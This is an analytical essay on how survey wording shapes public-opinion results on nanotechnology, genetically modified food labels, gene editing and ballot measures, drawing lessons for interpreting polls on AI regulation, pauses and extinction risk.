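In a telephone survey experiment that Michael Cobb published in 2005, each respondent heard one of ten descriptions of nanotechnology, some of which covered only benefits or only risks. Besley (2010), in *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology*, reports that these one-sided descriptions changed how people weighed benefits against risks. The survey had 1,536 respondents, according to Giles, Kuznesof and colleagues (2015) in *Consumer acceptance of and willingness to pay for food nanotechnology*. Divided evenly, that is about 150 people per description, so the margin of error on the difference between any two would be about 11 percentage points. The experiment is therefore better evidence that one-sided descriptions affect opinion than of the size of the effect.

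Other researchers asked several questions about specific risks and then several about specific benefits, instead of one question about the technology as a whole. Dietram Scheufele and colleagues did this by telephone, and Michael Siegrist and colleagues by post. According to Besley, their surveys also found more positive than negative attitudes, so the optimism in Hart's polls didn't depend on the single question.

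Separate questions can distinguish people who expect great benefits and great dangers from people who expect neither. On a net-benefit question, both groups will probably say that benefits and risks are about equal. A survey summary by the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a United States government programme, reports that nanotechnology researchers expected greater benefits than the public did in every category, but also saw higher risks to health and the environment. A single net-benefit question could have made the researchers look merely more optimistic.

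### Caution about food, fuels and regulation

In the 2007 poll, Hart also asked whether people would buy food enhanced with nanotechnology, which is close to a precautionary question. Seven percent said they would, 62 percent would need more information about the health risks and benefits first, and 29 percent would not. In the same poll, 30 percent thought after the description that nanotechnology's benefits outweighed its risks. So at least 21 percent of the sample thought the benefits outweighed the risks but still either refused the food or wanted more information.

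The 2009 poll gives a clearer comparison, although Hart asked the net-benefit question about synthetic biology, which redesigns living organisms, instead of nanotechnology. Hart Research Associates' *Nanotechnology, Synthetic Biology, & Public Opinion* (2009) reports that after a balanced description, 35 percent expected the risks to outweigh the benefits and 25 percent expected the reverse. Hart then asked whether the country should encourage or discourage the development of synthetic biofuels, and whether the federal government should regulate synthetic biology research.

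| View after the description | Encourage biofuels | Discourage biofuels | Agree that government should regulate research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh risks | 82% | 14% | 68% |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 22% | 71% | 62% |
| All adults | 52% | 38% | 66% |

People's view of the net benefit strongly predicted whether they wanted to encourage biofuels, but it had hardly any connection with whether they wanted regulation. The 6-point gap on regulation could easily be due to chance, given groups of about 250 and 350 people. Acquiescence may have inflated agreement somewhat, but it would not explain why optimists and pessimists answered so similarly. Optimists may want regulation so the technology can go ahead safely, while pessimists may want it because they fear the technology.

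Views of risk and precaution were more closely linked among specialists. *Scientists versus Regulators* (Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 404 experts in the United States and Canada in 2010. Each expert was randomly assigned one of two versions of the survey, and several questions had opposite meanings in the two versions. Experts who preferred precautionary regulation to voluntary or market-based approaches saw greater risks in nanotechnology. The survey can't show whether their caution came from what they knew about the risks or led them to judge the risks as higher.

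The experts' answers also varied with their jobs. Among people who develop nanomaterials, 81 percent thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 66 percent of scientists who study health and environmental effects and 58 percent of regulators and the scientists who advise them. Regulators were also the most likely to answer "don't know", at 23 percent, compared with 11 percent of developers. People can therefore answer "don't know" because they understand a subject well enough to see how much is uncertain, as well as because they have never heard of it. Only 23 percent of the experts approached took part, and the rate was lowest among developers, so these percentages may not represent each profession exactly.

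### The backlash that did not come

Some researchers expected public opinion to turn against nanotechnology or to divide over it. In the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Survey Finds Emotional Reactions to Nanotechnology*, John Gastil, one of Kahan's co-authors, said attitudes might split along the same lines as those on nuclear power and climate change once the technology became better known. Berkeley, California, had already acted in December 2006, becoming the first American government to regulate nanotechnology. It required companies and laboratories to report how they would handle nanoparticles safely, a rule Kahan and colleagues describe as very modest.

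Later surveys still found plenty of concern when they asked about risk directly. For *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders*, Capon, Gillespie and colleagues (2015) polled 1,355 Australian adults in 2013. Of those who gave an opinion, 66 percent agreed that manufactured nanomaterials were a risk to their health. A net-benefit question would probably have produced a lower figure, since people could see a risk but expect larger benefits. However, the interviewers did ask them to consider both risks and benefits. Acquiescence could also have raised the figure.

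The differences between products within the survey are more informative, because the format was the same for each. Eighty-five percent saw a risk in putting nanomaterials in food, 71 percent in medicines and 40 percent in tennis racquets and computers. Academics who worked in the field were less worried about every product, but they also ranked food as the riskiest.

This concern never became a large movement against the technology. Giles and colleagues, who reviewed research on nanotechnology in food and farming up to October 2015, found little evidence of consumer opposition and less organised campaigning than against genetically modified food, though some of the experiments they covered found people reluctant to accept it in food. In 2018, Harthorn described public acceptance as stable over time but conditional. She also warned that people hardly distinguish between different engineered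 nanomaterials, so a scandal over one could damage the reputation of all.

Kahan's experiment measured what happened when people read about nanotechnology's risks and benefits. Gastil's prediction may have failed because few people outside the experiment were reading about either. Besley found that news coverage was rare and mostly about technical progress, although more than 1,000 consumer products were already being sold as nanotechnology by 2010.

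### What carries over to AI

Far more people have experience of AI than had experience of nanotechnology when it was surveyed. In Hart's 2009 poll, 37 percent of Americans had heard nothing about nanotechnology. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey in summer 2026, 79 percent had used AI within the past month, and only 8 percent were unsure what its effect on the country would be. A description of AI therefore can't lead large numbers of people to form new opinions, as Hart's description of nanotechnology did. It would mostly have to change existing opinions, which should be harder.

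Nanotechnology is a closer parallel for AI policies that few people have considered, such as federal preemption of state laws, and perhaps for superhuman AI, which nobody has used. Answers about these topics probably depend heavily on how the question describes them, as answers about nanotechnology did when Hart's respondents first heard of it.

The format of a net-benefit question matters even when people do have views. The gap between Hart's 7 percent and Kahan's 36 percent resembles the one between YouGov and Quinnipiac on AI's effect on respondents' own lives. The weak link between views on net benefit and views on regulation carries over less clearly to AI, since pessimists in Annenberg's surveys were much more likely than optimists to want more rules for it.

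Gallup's findings on AI don't support the familiarity hypothesis either, since Americans' hopes for AI fell while their self-rated knowledge of it rose. It is less clear whether information will divide the public over AI as it divided Kahan's readers. Liberals' growing fear that AI could end humanity fits that pattern, but it may have other political causes. And after reading arguments from both sides in the University of Maryland's study, Republicans and Democrats were about equally in favour of testing AI programs before use. If a cultural split over AI's dangers is developing, it had not extended to support for such testing by the summer of 2025.

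AI already has far more pessimists than nanotechnology had before Hart's interviewers described it, so the calm reception of nanotechnology does not make a backlash against AI unlikely.

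## Wording experiments on genetically modified food and gene editing

Pollsters seldom asked about holding back nanotechnology or most other technologies. Lujan and colleagues noted in *Precaution in public* (2007) that few surveys had asked directly about precaution, except for a few such as a 1999 Norwegian survey with two such questions. The European Union's Eurobarometer surveys are more useful here because they asked the same people about both a precautionary statement and a net-benefit statement.

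### The Eurobarometer statements

The European Commission's *Europeans, Science and Technology* (2005) asked people, in home interviews in early 2005, whether they agreed or disagreed that a technology which "poses a risk that is not fully understood" should be stopped "even if it offers clear benefits". The last clause makes the trade-off explicit, since stopping the technology would mean losing those benefits. The wording is also stricter than "until it is proven safe", because it gives no condition for starting again. The European Commission's *Science and Technology* (2010) repeated the exercise five years later. The table gives percentages for the whole EU, which had 25 members in 2005 and 27 in 2010.

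| Statement | 2005 agree | 2005 disagree | 2010 agree | 2010 disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a technology whose risk is poorly understood, despite its benefits | 51 | 21 | 49 | 22 |
| The benefits of science are greater than its harmful effects | 52 | 14 | 46 | 20 |

The 2005 survey used a split ballot, dividing 24,895 people into two halves and reading each half a different list of statements. The split was not meant to test wording. The same half, 12,526 people, heard both statements in the table, so the answers to the two can be compared.

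Over five years, the lead for the benefits of science shrank from 38 points to 26, while the lead for stopping risky technologies slipped only from 30 to 27. In AI polls, too, demand for caution is steadier than the balance of good and harm. EU enlargement can't explain the drop in the lead for the benefits of science, because Bulgaria and Romania, which joined during that period, were at or above the average on that question in 2005.

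It is less certain that support for the precautionary answer held steady, because the wording changed. The 2010 version described risks as "uncertain and not yet fully understood" and benefits as "expected" instead of clear. Both changes make stopping easier to accept, so they may have hidden a slight fall in public caution.

In 2005, 51 percent wanted to stop such technologies and 14 percent disagreed that the benefits of science exceed the harm. At least 37 percent therefore took the cautious position but not the pessimistic one. The same subtraction gave 20 to 33 percent for the AI polls. Part of the difference comes from Eurobarometer's "neither agree nor disagree" option, which 29 percent chose when asked about the benefits of science.

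The same respondents also judged a third statement, that attaching too much importance to poorly understood risks means missing out on technological progress, and 51 percent agreed. Among people who wanted to stop risky technologies, 54 percent agreed, so more than a quarter of the whole sample endorsed both statements. A person can consistently hold both views by accepting slower progress to avoid risk, although the European Commission called the two results somewhat contradictory. Acquiescence would produce the same pattern, and nothing in the survey distinguishes the two explanations. Among people who rejected the cautious rule, 67 percent agreed with the third statement. That 13-point difference is modest for two statements written as opposites.

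Agreement about missing out was 52 percent in 2010, when the wording had changed from "will miss out" to "could miss out". It reached 57 percent in the survey behind the European Commission's *Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI), Science and Technology* (2013), according to the Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation concerned with responsible innovation. In 2010, 63 percent of people who were more interested in science agreed, compared with 39 percent of those who weren't. The European Commission found only small differences between social groups in views on stopping risky technologies.

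Across the 25 member states of 2005, precautionary and net-benefit answers were only loosely connected. The correlation between the share who would stop a risky technology and the share who put the benefits of science above the harm was about −0.1. Support for stopping was highest in Slovenia, at 74 percent, and lowest in the Czech Republic, at 27 percent, but similar shares in the two countries saw more benefit than harm (40 and 44 percent). Support for stopping was more closely related to the share calling genetically modified food dangerous, with a correlation of about 0.5. A national habit of agreeing with statements could account for some of this relationship. Each country's figures rest on a few hundred people, which adds noise to both correlations.

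Later Eurobarometer questions on regulation show a milder version of the contrast. The European Commission's *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025) reports that in autumn 2024, 83 percent of respondents thought science and technology had a positive influence on society. In the same survey, 54 percent wanted the government to regulate them tightly, while 44 percent would let them operate freely in the market. At least 37 percent therefore saw their influence as positive and also wanted tight regulation.

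### Labels on genetically modified food

Genetically modified (GM) food contains ingredients from organisms whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory. In the United States, the main political question was whether the law should require GM food to be labeled. A label is a weak form of precaution because it leaves the product on sale and lets each buyer decide.

In October 2013, Hallman, Cuite and Morin (2013) asked about GM food labels in several ways for *Public Perceptions of Labeling Genetically Modified Foods*. As Big Think describes the survey, they first asked, without mentioning GM food, what information people would like to see on food labels that wasn't already there. Only 7 percent named GM ingredients. They then asked what people knew about GM food and found that they knew little. Later they asked directly whether GM food should have to carry a label, and 73 percent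 said yes, as ISAAA's *Rutgers Study Americans' Perceptions on GM Food Labeling* (2013) reports. When people were asked to rate the importance of such information, 59 percent called it very or extremely important.

All three questions went to the same people, so at least 66 percent of the sample wanted a mandatory label that they hadn't thought to ask for. The opening question measured salience, or how much the issue mattered to people unprompted, while the direct question measured which side they would take once someone raised it. Few people could list everything they would like to know about their food, so a low figure on the opening question doesn't make the answers to the direct question false.

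Another reason the opening question probably understated demand for GM labels is that it asked only about information missing from labels. Anyone who thought GM ingredients were already labeled had no reason to name them. In an earlier national survey from Rutgers University, described in Choices (2005), 28 percent wrongly believed that the law required GM labels and 40 percent didn't know.

Every respondent got the questions in the same order, so the survey can't show how much the intervening questions raised support for labels. Hallman concluded, in Rutgers' *Most Americans Pay Little Attention to Genetically Modified Foods, Survey Says*, that the demand for GM labels varies greatly with the way pollsters ask about it. That is fair for the share of respondents who bring up labels unprompted, but less clearly true of the direct question, because everyone in the study got the same wording.

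### Labels on food containing DNA

In January 2015, Oklahoma State University's monthly survey of about 1,000 food consumers included "mandatory labels on foods containing DNA" in a list of possible government policies. DNA carries genetic information and is present in practically every food from plants or animals. About 80 percent of respondents supported the DNA label, and about 82 percent supported labels on food made with genetic engineering.

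McFadden and Lusk (2016), in *What consumers don't know about genetically modified food*, also found nearly equal support for the two labels, and they question whether such polls should motivate policy. Their argument is strong against treating four-in-five support for a GM label as evidence that people have weighed the risks of genetic modification, because about as many people back a label that would go on almost everything in the shop. The question includes no cost or competing policy, and answering "yes" sounds responsible. Many other regulations that sound careful would presumably get similar support.

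About a third of McFadden and Lusk's respondents thought that vegetables contain no DNA, while about 80 percent supported the DNA label. Nearly half the sample must therefore have supported the label without holding that belief, so the more mocking reading, that most Americans don't know food has DNA in it, is too strong.

A better explanation is that respondents assumed the question made sense. People who read about a label for food "containing DNA" can reasonably infer that the phrase refers to something added or altered, since otherwise nobody would propose a label. They then answer the question they think the pollster meant. Respondents seem to have done the same with the Monetary Control Act, guessing that an unfamiliar bill was meant to curb inflation. On this view, the 80 percent did want to be told about unusual genetic interference with their food, although the question's wording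 didn't describe that.

Adding a sentence explaining that all plants and animals contain DNA could help distinguish the two explanations. If people approve of cautious rules in general, the sentence should make little difference. If they misread the term, it should sharply cut support for the DNA label and leave support for the GM label about the same. The Oklahoma State item included no such sentence. Either way, when AI questions use terms like "frontier model" or "superintelligence" without defining them, measured support for regulation may include support for regulating whatever respondents imagine the terms mean.

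McFadden and Lusk also gave people the option of leaving decisions about GM food to experts, and most preferred it. This doesn't contradict the support for labels, which let consumers choose, but it shows how much responses depend on the alternatives offered. A politician could cite the same sample to support letting either shoppers or scientists decide.

### Confidence and knowledge

In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most* (2019), Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked American adults to rate their opposition to GM food and their understanding of it, then quizzed them on science and genetics. As opposition became more extreme, quiz scores fell and self-rated understanding rose. Moderate respondents who rated their understanding higher also tended to score higher on the quiz, but the strongest opponents who did so tended to score lower.

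Fernbach's team found similar results in a parallel study in the United States, France and Germany and in another on gene therapy, which treats disease by changing a patient's genes. The pattern did not appear for climate change. In 2022 Nicholas Light, Fernbach and others studied several more subjects on which scientists largely agree. They again found that the people furthest from the consensus were the most confident and knew the least, though the pattern was weaker on subjects that divide people by politics or religion.

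These studies are correlational, so they can't show that ignorance causes opposition. Someone who has decided against GM food may read a lot of material from campaigners, feel well informed, and still answer questions about atoms and genes incorrectly. The quiz is also irrelevant to some common objections, such as the power of seed companies.

Simone Lackner and colleagues (2023) later used four large surveys from Europe and the United States, spanning 30 years, and measured overconfidence by how often people gave a wrong answer instead of "don't know". Overconfidence peaked among people with intermediate knowledge, who also had the least positive attitudes to science. This counts against a simple rule that the less people know, the more hostile they are. It doesn't refute Fernbach's finding, because the surveys covered science in general and measured confidence differently. Fernbach also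 sorted people by opposition, while Lackner sorted them by knowledge, and the strongest opponents can have the lowest average score even if most people with low scores aren't opponents.

Answering a quiz can change people's views a little. After answering a list of factual questions about GM food, McFadden and Lusk's respondents rated their own knowledge somewhat lower and the food slightly safer. The study compared people's answers before and after the quiz, so some of the change may come from being asked twice. Texts on AI and the environment also made readers feel less informed.

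The direction is different for AI, where the people who scored highest on Bryson Gillette's test were the most worried about extinction. Two of that test's correct answers described alarming abilities, and a quiz on genetics has no such items. Whether informed people seem calmer or more worried than others depends partly on which facts the researcher chooses to test.

### What to call it

In early research on GM food, the name of the technology seemed to affect people's reactions. *Public Perceptions Of Genetically Modified Foods* (Hallman, Hebden and colleagues, 2003) found that "biotechnology" got the most positive reactions and "genetic modification" the most negative, while people associated "genetic engineering" with cloning. "Biotechnology" is also the broadest of the three terms, covering medicines as well as crops, so some of its advantage may come from its wider meaning.

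Choi reports in *Americans unsure about GM foods* that, in the same survey, mentioning possible benefits often raised approval significantly. Overall approval had fallen since earlier surveys, but Hallman told Choi that disapproval wasn't growing and that people were moving to "don't know" instead. The drop in approval would be easy to misreport as a backlash.

In *A CRISPR New World* (2017), Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested whether attitudes to gene editing, which changes DNA at chosen places, depend on what it is called. They surveyed 2,493 Americans about research on modifying human genes. Everyone read a short description that called the technology genetic "editing", "engineering", "hacking", "modification" or "surgery", chosen at random. The name made no difference to people's attitudes, but support was slightly lower when the description spelled out risks such as unintended mutations.

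With about 500 people for each name, a difference of roughly an eighth of a standard deviation between any two names would have been distinguishable from chance. Bingaman and colleagues found a difference of 0.17 between a hopeful and a frightening sentence about AI, so a naming effect of that size would probably have shown up. Weisberg's respondents were also given a description. A name probably has most influence when people know little else about the subject, as was the case for many people asked about GM food in 2003.

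### What it is for

A technology's purpose affects attitudes to it much more than its name does. *Agricultural Biotech And Public Attitudes In The EU*, by the social psychologist George Gaskell, compares European attitudes to seven uses of biotechnology, including genetic tests, medicines, crops, cloned animals and food. People saw more risk in the applications they considered less useful, found them less morally acceptable and supported them less. Gaskell calls usefulness a precondition for support, and thinks the lack of obvious benefits to shoppers may have made GM food look more dangerous as well as less worthwhile.

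Europeans' support for biotechnology depended on more than perceived risk. According to Times Higher Education's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005*, an extract from another Eurobarometer report, Europeans thought gene therapy was risky but supported it because they found it useful and morally acceptable. They saw GM food as risky, morally unacceptable and not useful, and a majority did not want to encourage it. These results seem at odds with responses to the precautionary statement of the same year, in which half of Europeans would stop any technology with a poorly understood risk despite "clear benefits". Respondents may have thought that doctors understood the risk of gene therapy well enough. It is at least as likely that people find it easier to endorse a general rule about technology than to apply it to a particular treatment.

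The randomised evidence comes from a later study by Gaskell and colleagues, *Public views on gene editing and its uses* (2017), which surveyed more than 11,000 people in ten European countries and the United States. Each respondent read about one case of gene editing, meant either to treat a disease or to enhance a healthy person's abilities, and done either in an adult or before birth. People were more favourable to treatment than to enhancement, and to editing adults than to editing before birth. Because each person judged only one case, these differences can't come from respondents trying to look consistent or discerning across several cases.

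Polls that ask each respondent about several purposes for gene editing find large gaps in support. In a Pew Research Center survey in spring 2018, 72 percent of Americans said changing a baby's genes was an appropriate use of medical technology if it was to treat a serious condition the baby would have at birth, 60 percent if it was to reduce the risk of a serious disease later in life, and 19 percent if it was to make the baby more intelligent. In an Associated Press and NORC poll that December, about seven in ten favoured editing to prevent an incurable or fatal inherited disease, and about seven in ten opposed using it to alter abilities such as intelligence.

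Pew also asked about the technique on the condition that developing it meant testing on human embryos, and 33 percent still called it appropriate while 65 percent said it would take technology too far. At least 37 percent of the sample must have approved of treating a sick baby this way but rejected the research that might be needed to do it. Questions on AI regulation that mention slower innovation rarely reduce support that much. Many people have a moral objection to embryo research itself, but not to a delay of unstated length.

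Answers also changed when Pew asked about gene editing's overall effect on society instead of whether it was appropriate. In November 2021, Pew asked whether widespread gene editing to greatly reduce babies' risk of serious disease would be good or bad for society. Thirty percent said good, 30 percent bad and 39 percent weren't sure. In 2018, when the choice was between "appropriate" and "taking technology too far", 60 percent had called gene editing for nearly the same purpose appropriate. Among people who took a side, 61 percent were in favour in 2018 and 50 percent in 2021, so the "not sure" option explains only part of the 30-point fall. The rest may come from a real change in opinion over three years, or people may be less favourable when they imagine everyone using gene editing than when they consider an individual family.

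### Who has to agree first

Questions about gene drives come closer to measuring views on the burden of proof. A gene drive is a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population, for instance to reduce the number of mosquitoes. ARC2020, a European network that campaigns on farming policy, describes a poll in which respondents read that some scientists wanted to test the promised benefits in nature and that others feared irreversible harm. Between 61 and 65 percent then agreed that there should be global consensus before anyone authorises a release of organisms whose genetic changes could spread worldwide.

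This condition is demanding because a single objecting government could block the release. Like "proven safe", it may amount to a ban. The question included no information about how long consensus would take or whether it was achievable, and respondents could easily have agreed because they wanted countries to consult one another.

### Effect sizes beside those for AI

The table sets these results beside the nearest equivalents for AI. The units differ, so it compares orders of magnitude only.

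| What changes | Genetics and nanotechnology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Name | No detectable effect of five names for gene editing; "genetic modification" liked less than "biotechnology" in 2003 | "AI" or "robots": 2% of the scale, not significant |
| Mention of risks or benefits | Slight fall in support for gene editing when risks are explicit | Hopeful or frightening sentence: 5% of the scale |
| Purpose or use | 53 points between treating a baby's disease and raising its intelligence; 45 points between seeing a risk in nanomaterials in food and in tennis racquets | 51 points between expecting AI to help medical research and to help privacy |
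| Alternative to a ban | No comparable test | 42 points between "no regulation" and "guardrails" |

The experiments on names randomly assigned people to wordings, while the large gaps for purpose come from asking the same people about several uses. Asking about disease just before intelligence may widen the gap. Gaskell's randomised study suggests that a real difference remains without this effect, but the 53-point gap did not come from a wording experiment. Changing the purpose also changes the policy under discussion, so people are likely to answer differently about a cure than about a cosmetic improvement.

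When two AI polls disagree, readers can first check whether the polls asked about different uses or types of system, or offered different alternatives to the policy. Any of these differences could easily explain a gap of 20 points, while a different label for the same system is unlikely to explain one that large.

Evidence on the burden of proof is much thinner, because none of these studies randomly varied who has to prove what. Among people who took a side on the 2005 Eurobarometer statement, 71 percent would stop a poorly understood technology with clear benefits. In Verasight's 2025 poll, which didn't mention any benefits, 81 percent of those who took a side favoured a pause on powerful AI. The polls differ in year, continent and technology, so the 10-point gap can't be attributed to the words "clear benefits".

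## Poll numbers compared with votes and laws

Between 2012 and 2014, voters in four American states rejected measures that would have required companies to label GM food, although pollsters had found large majorities in favor of labeling.

The table shows how far support fell in each state. The polls and results for three states come from Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 37* (2012), *Oregon Measure 92* (2014) and *Colorado Mandatory Labeling of GMOs Initiative* (2014). Washington's result comes from its Secretary of State's *Initiative to the Legislature 522* (2013). Its October poll comes from Food Safety News, which also reported the change since September. In each pair, the first figure is the share in favour of labels.

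| State | Early poll | Last poll listed | Result | Money for | Money against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2012 | 61–25 (Sept) | 39–50 | 48.6–51.4 | $8.9m | $45.6m |
| Washington, 2013 | 66–21 (Sept) | 46–42 | 48.9–51.1 | $8.4m | about $22m |
| Oregon, 2014 | 77–12 (June) | 42–48 | 49.97–50.03 | $11.3m | $20.9m |
| Colorado, 2014 | None | 30–49 | 34.5–65.5 | $0.7m | $12.7m |

Food Safety News' *Big Setback for Right to Know About GM Foods* (2012) gives California's spending figures. For Washington, Food Safety News (2013) gives the supporters' total. The opponents' total is that figure subtracted from the $30 million that The Washington Times (2013) reported for the whole campaign.

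Oregon's measure lost by 837 votes out of more than 1.5 million (Cooper, 2014, *Oregon certifies recount results*). Four polls in the last month had ranged from an 8-point lead for the measure to a 6-point deficit. Late polls were much closer to the results than early ones, but they were still too imprecise to predict the winner of a race this close.

### Why support fell

A general question about labels lets people assume that labels are free. In September 2012, McFadden and Lusk (2013), in *Effects of Cost and Campaign Advertising on Support for California's Proposition 37*, showed 1,003 Californians the text from the official voter guide, and 75 percent intended to vote Yes. They then asked the Yes voters whether they would still do so if the measure raised food costs by a percentage that varied at random from 5 to 25. Only 388 of the 756 said they would, which is 39 percent of the whole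 sample. Even at the smaller increases, nearly a third of Yes voters withdrew their support.

The question presented the price rise as a fact, but in the real campaigns the price was in dispute. Opponents in California and Oregon said that labels would cost a family hundreds of dollars a year. ECONorthwest, a consulting firm working for a group that backed the Oregon measure, estimated a median cost of $2.30 per person. Voters who accepted that estimate had almost no reason to switch. Support can therefore fall because opponents claim high costs, whether or not the claims are accurate.

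Opponents also made arguments that weren't about cost. McFadden and Lusk randomly showed each respondent one of two real television advertisements and asked again how they would vote. The No advertisement, which criticized loopholes in the measure such as its exemption for prepared food, lowered support from 75 to 59 percent. The Yes advertisement, which attacked large companies, left support at 76 percent. Supporters had less room to gain, since three-quarters of the sample already agreed with them. The 16-point drop is large for one advertisement, but people answered right after watching it, without hearing a reply, so it probably overstates the advertisement's effect when it aired on television.

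Criticism of this kind can't appear in a general poll because a general idea has no loopholes. Ballotpedia lists 17 California newspapers that opposed Proposition 37 and 4 that supported it, and several of the opponents said they favoured labels but disliked the text. Some voters apparently agreed. After the defeat, a poll commissioned by the Center for Food Safety, which had campaigned for labels, found that 67 percent of voters still supported mandatory labels, including 21 percent of those who had voted No. Those No voters would be about 11 percent of the electorate, and adding every Yes voter brings the total to only 59 or 60 percent, so the poll's sample must have leaned towards supporters or included people who had skipped the measure. Even so, the original majority seems to have reflected real support for labels in principle.

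### How usual the fall is

Support for California ballot measures tends to shrink, but seldom by this much. *Who Changes Their Minds About Propositions?* (Jarvis, 2013), a preliminary study of 89 measures from 1998 to 2010, found that the share in favour in the first poll was on average 1.4 points above the final result. Opposition grew by nearly 18 points, because undecided people mostly voted No or didn't vote on the measure. With undecided people left out, support fell by about 11 points on average. It fell by more than 20 points for 17 measures and rose for 14.

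By the same calculation, support for GM labels fell by 22 points in California, 27 in Washington and 37 in Oregon. Oregon's drop is partly due to wording, since the June poll asked about labels in general and not about the measure. The Field Poll, which Jarvis used, reads voters the official ballot text, so its early results already reflect some of the details that opponents later attack.

Of the 46 measures with more than 50 percent support in their first poll, 26 passed, compared with 16 of the 43 that began lower. An early majority is therefore weak evidence that a measure will succeed. Support in the first poll correlated only weakly with the final vote (0.32), while support in the last poll correlated strongly (0.80).

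Money was probably partly why the label measures lost so much ground. Opponents outspent supporters by about 2 to 1 in Oregon, 2.6 to 1 in Washington, 5 to 1 in California and 17 to 1 in Colorado, and the measures lost by wider margins where the spending gap was larger. But four elections are too few to separate the effect of money from that of politics. *GM Labeling Regulation by Plebiscite* (Bovay and Alston, 2016) found that support for Democrats was the main predictor of how California precincts voted. Using those patterns, it projected that labels would win a majority in only three states and the District of Columbia. *Financing Direct Democracy*, a study of California initiatives from 1976 to 2004, found that spending had strong effects on both sides. Supporters tend to spend most when their measure is already in trouble, which makes their spending look ineffective and had led earlier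 researchers to think that only opponents' money worked.

Restrictions on GM food succeeded in some places. Voters in Maui County, Hawaii, narrowly approved a moratorium on growing GM crops on the same day that Oregon and Colorado rejected labels, according to WGBH's *Colorado, Oregon Reject GMO Labeling* (2014). Vermont's legislature had passed a label law that spring without a popular vote. Hawaii and Vermont are two of the three states where Bovay and Alston expected labels to win. In 2016 Congress overrode Vermont's law with a national rule that let companies put the information behind a scannable code. Majority support for labels in polls had eventually led to a federal law weaker than the state law it replaced.

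### Laws on AI

The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. Polls from that summer had found majorities against the moratorium. The vote is the strongest evidence that lawmakers follow the polls on AI, but it is a poor measure of what senators wanted. Ted Cruz, who had promoted the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed, and party leaders tried again to pass one within months. Public opposition may have helped to stop both attempts, but it didn't end the policy. The Institute for Family Studies notes that after the second attempt failed, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to draft a "minimally burdensome" national framework for Congress.

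Knapp (2026), in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, argues that legislators and lobbyists have come to see preemption as a losing issue with voters. He also points to laws that states have passed. California's SB 53 makes the developers of the most advanced AI disclose safety information and report incidents, and protects whistleblowers. New York requires advertisers to say when a performer is AI-generated. Illinois passed an AI accountability law in 2026 that the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. Knapp works for an advocacy group that wants such laws, and he cites no polling for his claim about voters, but states did pass these laws, which go in the direction the polls favour.

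None of these laws holds a system back until someone proves it safe. California came closer with SB 1047, a bill on safety tests and liability that polled well even when an opponent helped write the poll, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which became law a year later, kept the transparency requirements and dropped most of the rest. Colorado has also replaced its AI law with a weaker one. So far, legislators have acted on the large majorities for some kind of oversight, and much less on the majorities for delay.

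Local decisions on data centres are the closest thing to a popular vote on AI. Neighbours bear the noise and the demand for power and water while most of the benefits go elsewhere, so, as with the Maui moratorium, a campaign against restrictions has less to offer them. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centres rose sharply during 2026, while views of AI's impact on the country barely changed. A council's refusal of a data centre is therefore weak evidence that its voters would support restricting AI itself.

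### How much AI matters to voters

A majority is more likely to survive a campaign, and to influence politicians, if its members care about the issue. The evidence on how much people care about AI is mixed. In early 2025 Rethink Priorities asked about 5,600 American adults how much they worried about AI's impact, and 56 percent said only a little or not at all. A random half of the sample also rated statements about AI on a scale from −3 to +3. They tended to agree that AI poses significant danger, with an average rating of 1.2, while the statement in favour of accelerating AI averaged −0.3. Many people evidently accept that AI is dangerous without being worried about it, and a precautionary question doesn't distinguish them from people who worry a lot.

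Worry about AI has been rising and appears to have reached family life. In January 2026, the Institute for Family Studies found that 38 percent of registered voters with children at home worried about what AI would mean for their children's job prospects. The same share worried about the country's political direction, and 21 percent worried about climate change. Health (51 percent) and crime (50 percent) were the most common worries. Parents chose from a list, so, as with GM food labels, more of them probably picked AI than would have raised it themselves.

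The institute also concludes that voters are willing to vote against candidates because of the candidates' positions on AI. People who have just answered a series of questions about AI are likely to overstate how much it would affect their vote. The November 2026 midterm results can't show whether those positions changed votes either, since the candidates also differed in many other ways.

### The comparison with slaughterhouses

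Critics of AI polls sometimes cite surveys by the Sentience Institute, an American think tank concerned with animals, in which nearly half of adults supported banning slaughterhouses. Most of those adults eat meat, and no legislature is close to passing such a ban. The critics argue that majority support for pausing AI may be just as weak.

Researchers at Rethink Priorities replied that a ban on slaughterhouses would take away something most respondents buy every week, while a pause on AI would change little that they notice. People may also feel that they ought to oppose cruelty to animals, and answer accordingly. The researchers looked briefly for a similar pressure in answers about AI and found none in either direction. When Rethink Priorities ran the animal survey with better questions of its own, support fell to about 15 percent, whereas support for an AI pause was between 51 and 69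 percent in its own poll and YouGov's.

The last point is the most convincing, because it compares how each result changed with the wording. But those AI questions all offered a choice between a pause and no pause. When AIPI offered guardrails as an alternative, support for a ban on more powerful AI fell by 42 points, a larger drop than for slaughterhouses. The argument from self-interest is also weaker than it looks. Labels seemed to cost nothing until someone mentioned their effect on grocery bills, and the trade-offs in AI polls are slower innovation or a lead for China, never a price that respondents would pay themselves.

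### Forecasts and answer formats

Surveys also ask people how likely AI is to cause a disaster, and the answer format can affect their estimates more than anything in the question. In a 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 American college graduates for the probability that humanity will go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5 percent, close to the experts' 6 percent and above the 1 percent given by superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction.

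FRI then surveyed people from the same sample using a different format, which listed ten events with known odds, from a coin landing tails to a newborn becoming president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than 5 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million.

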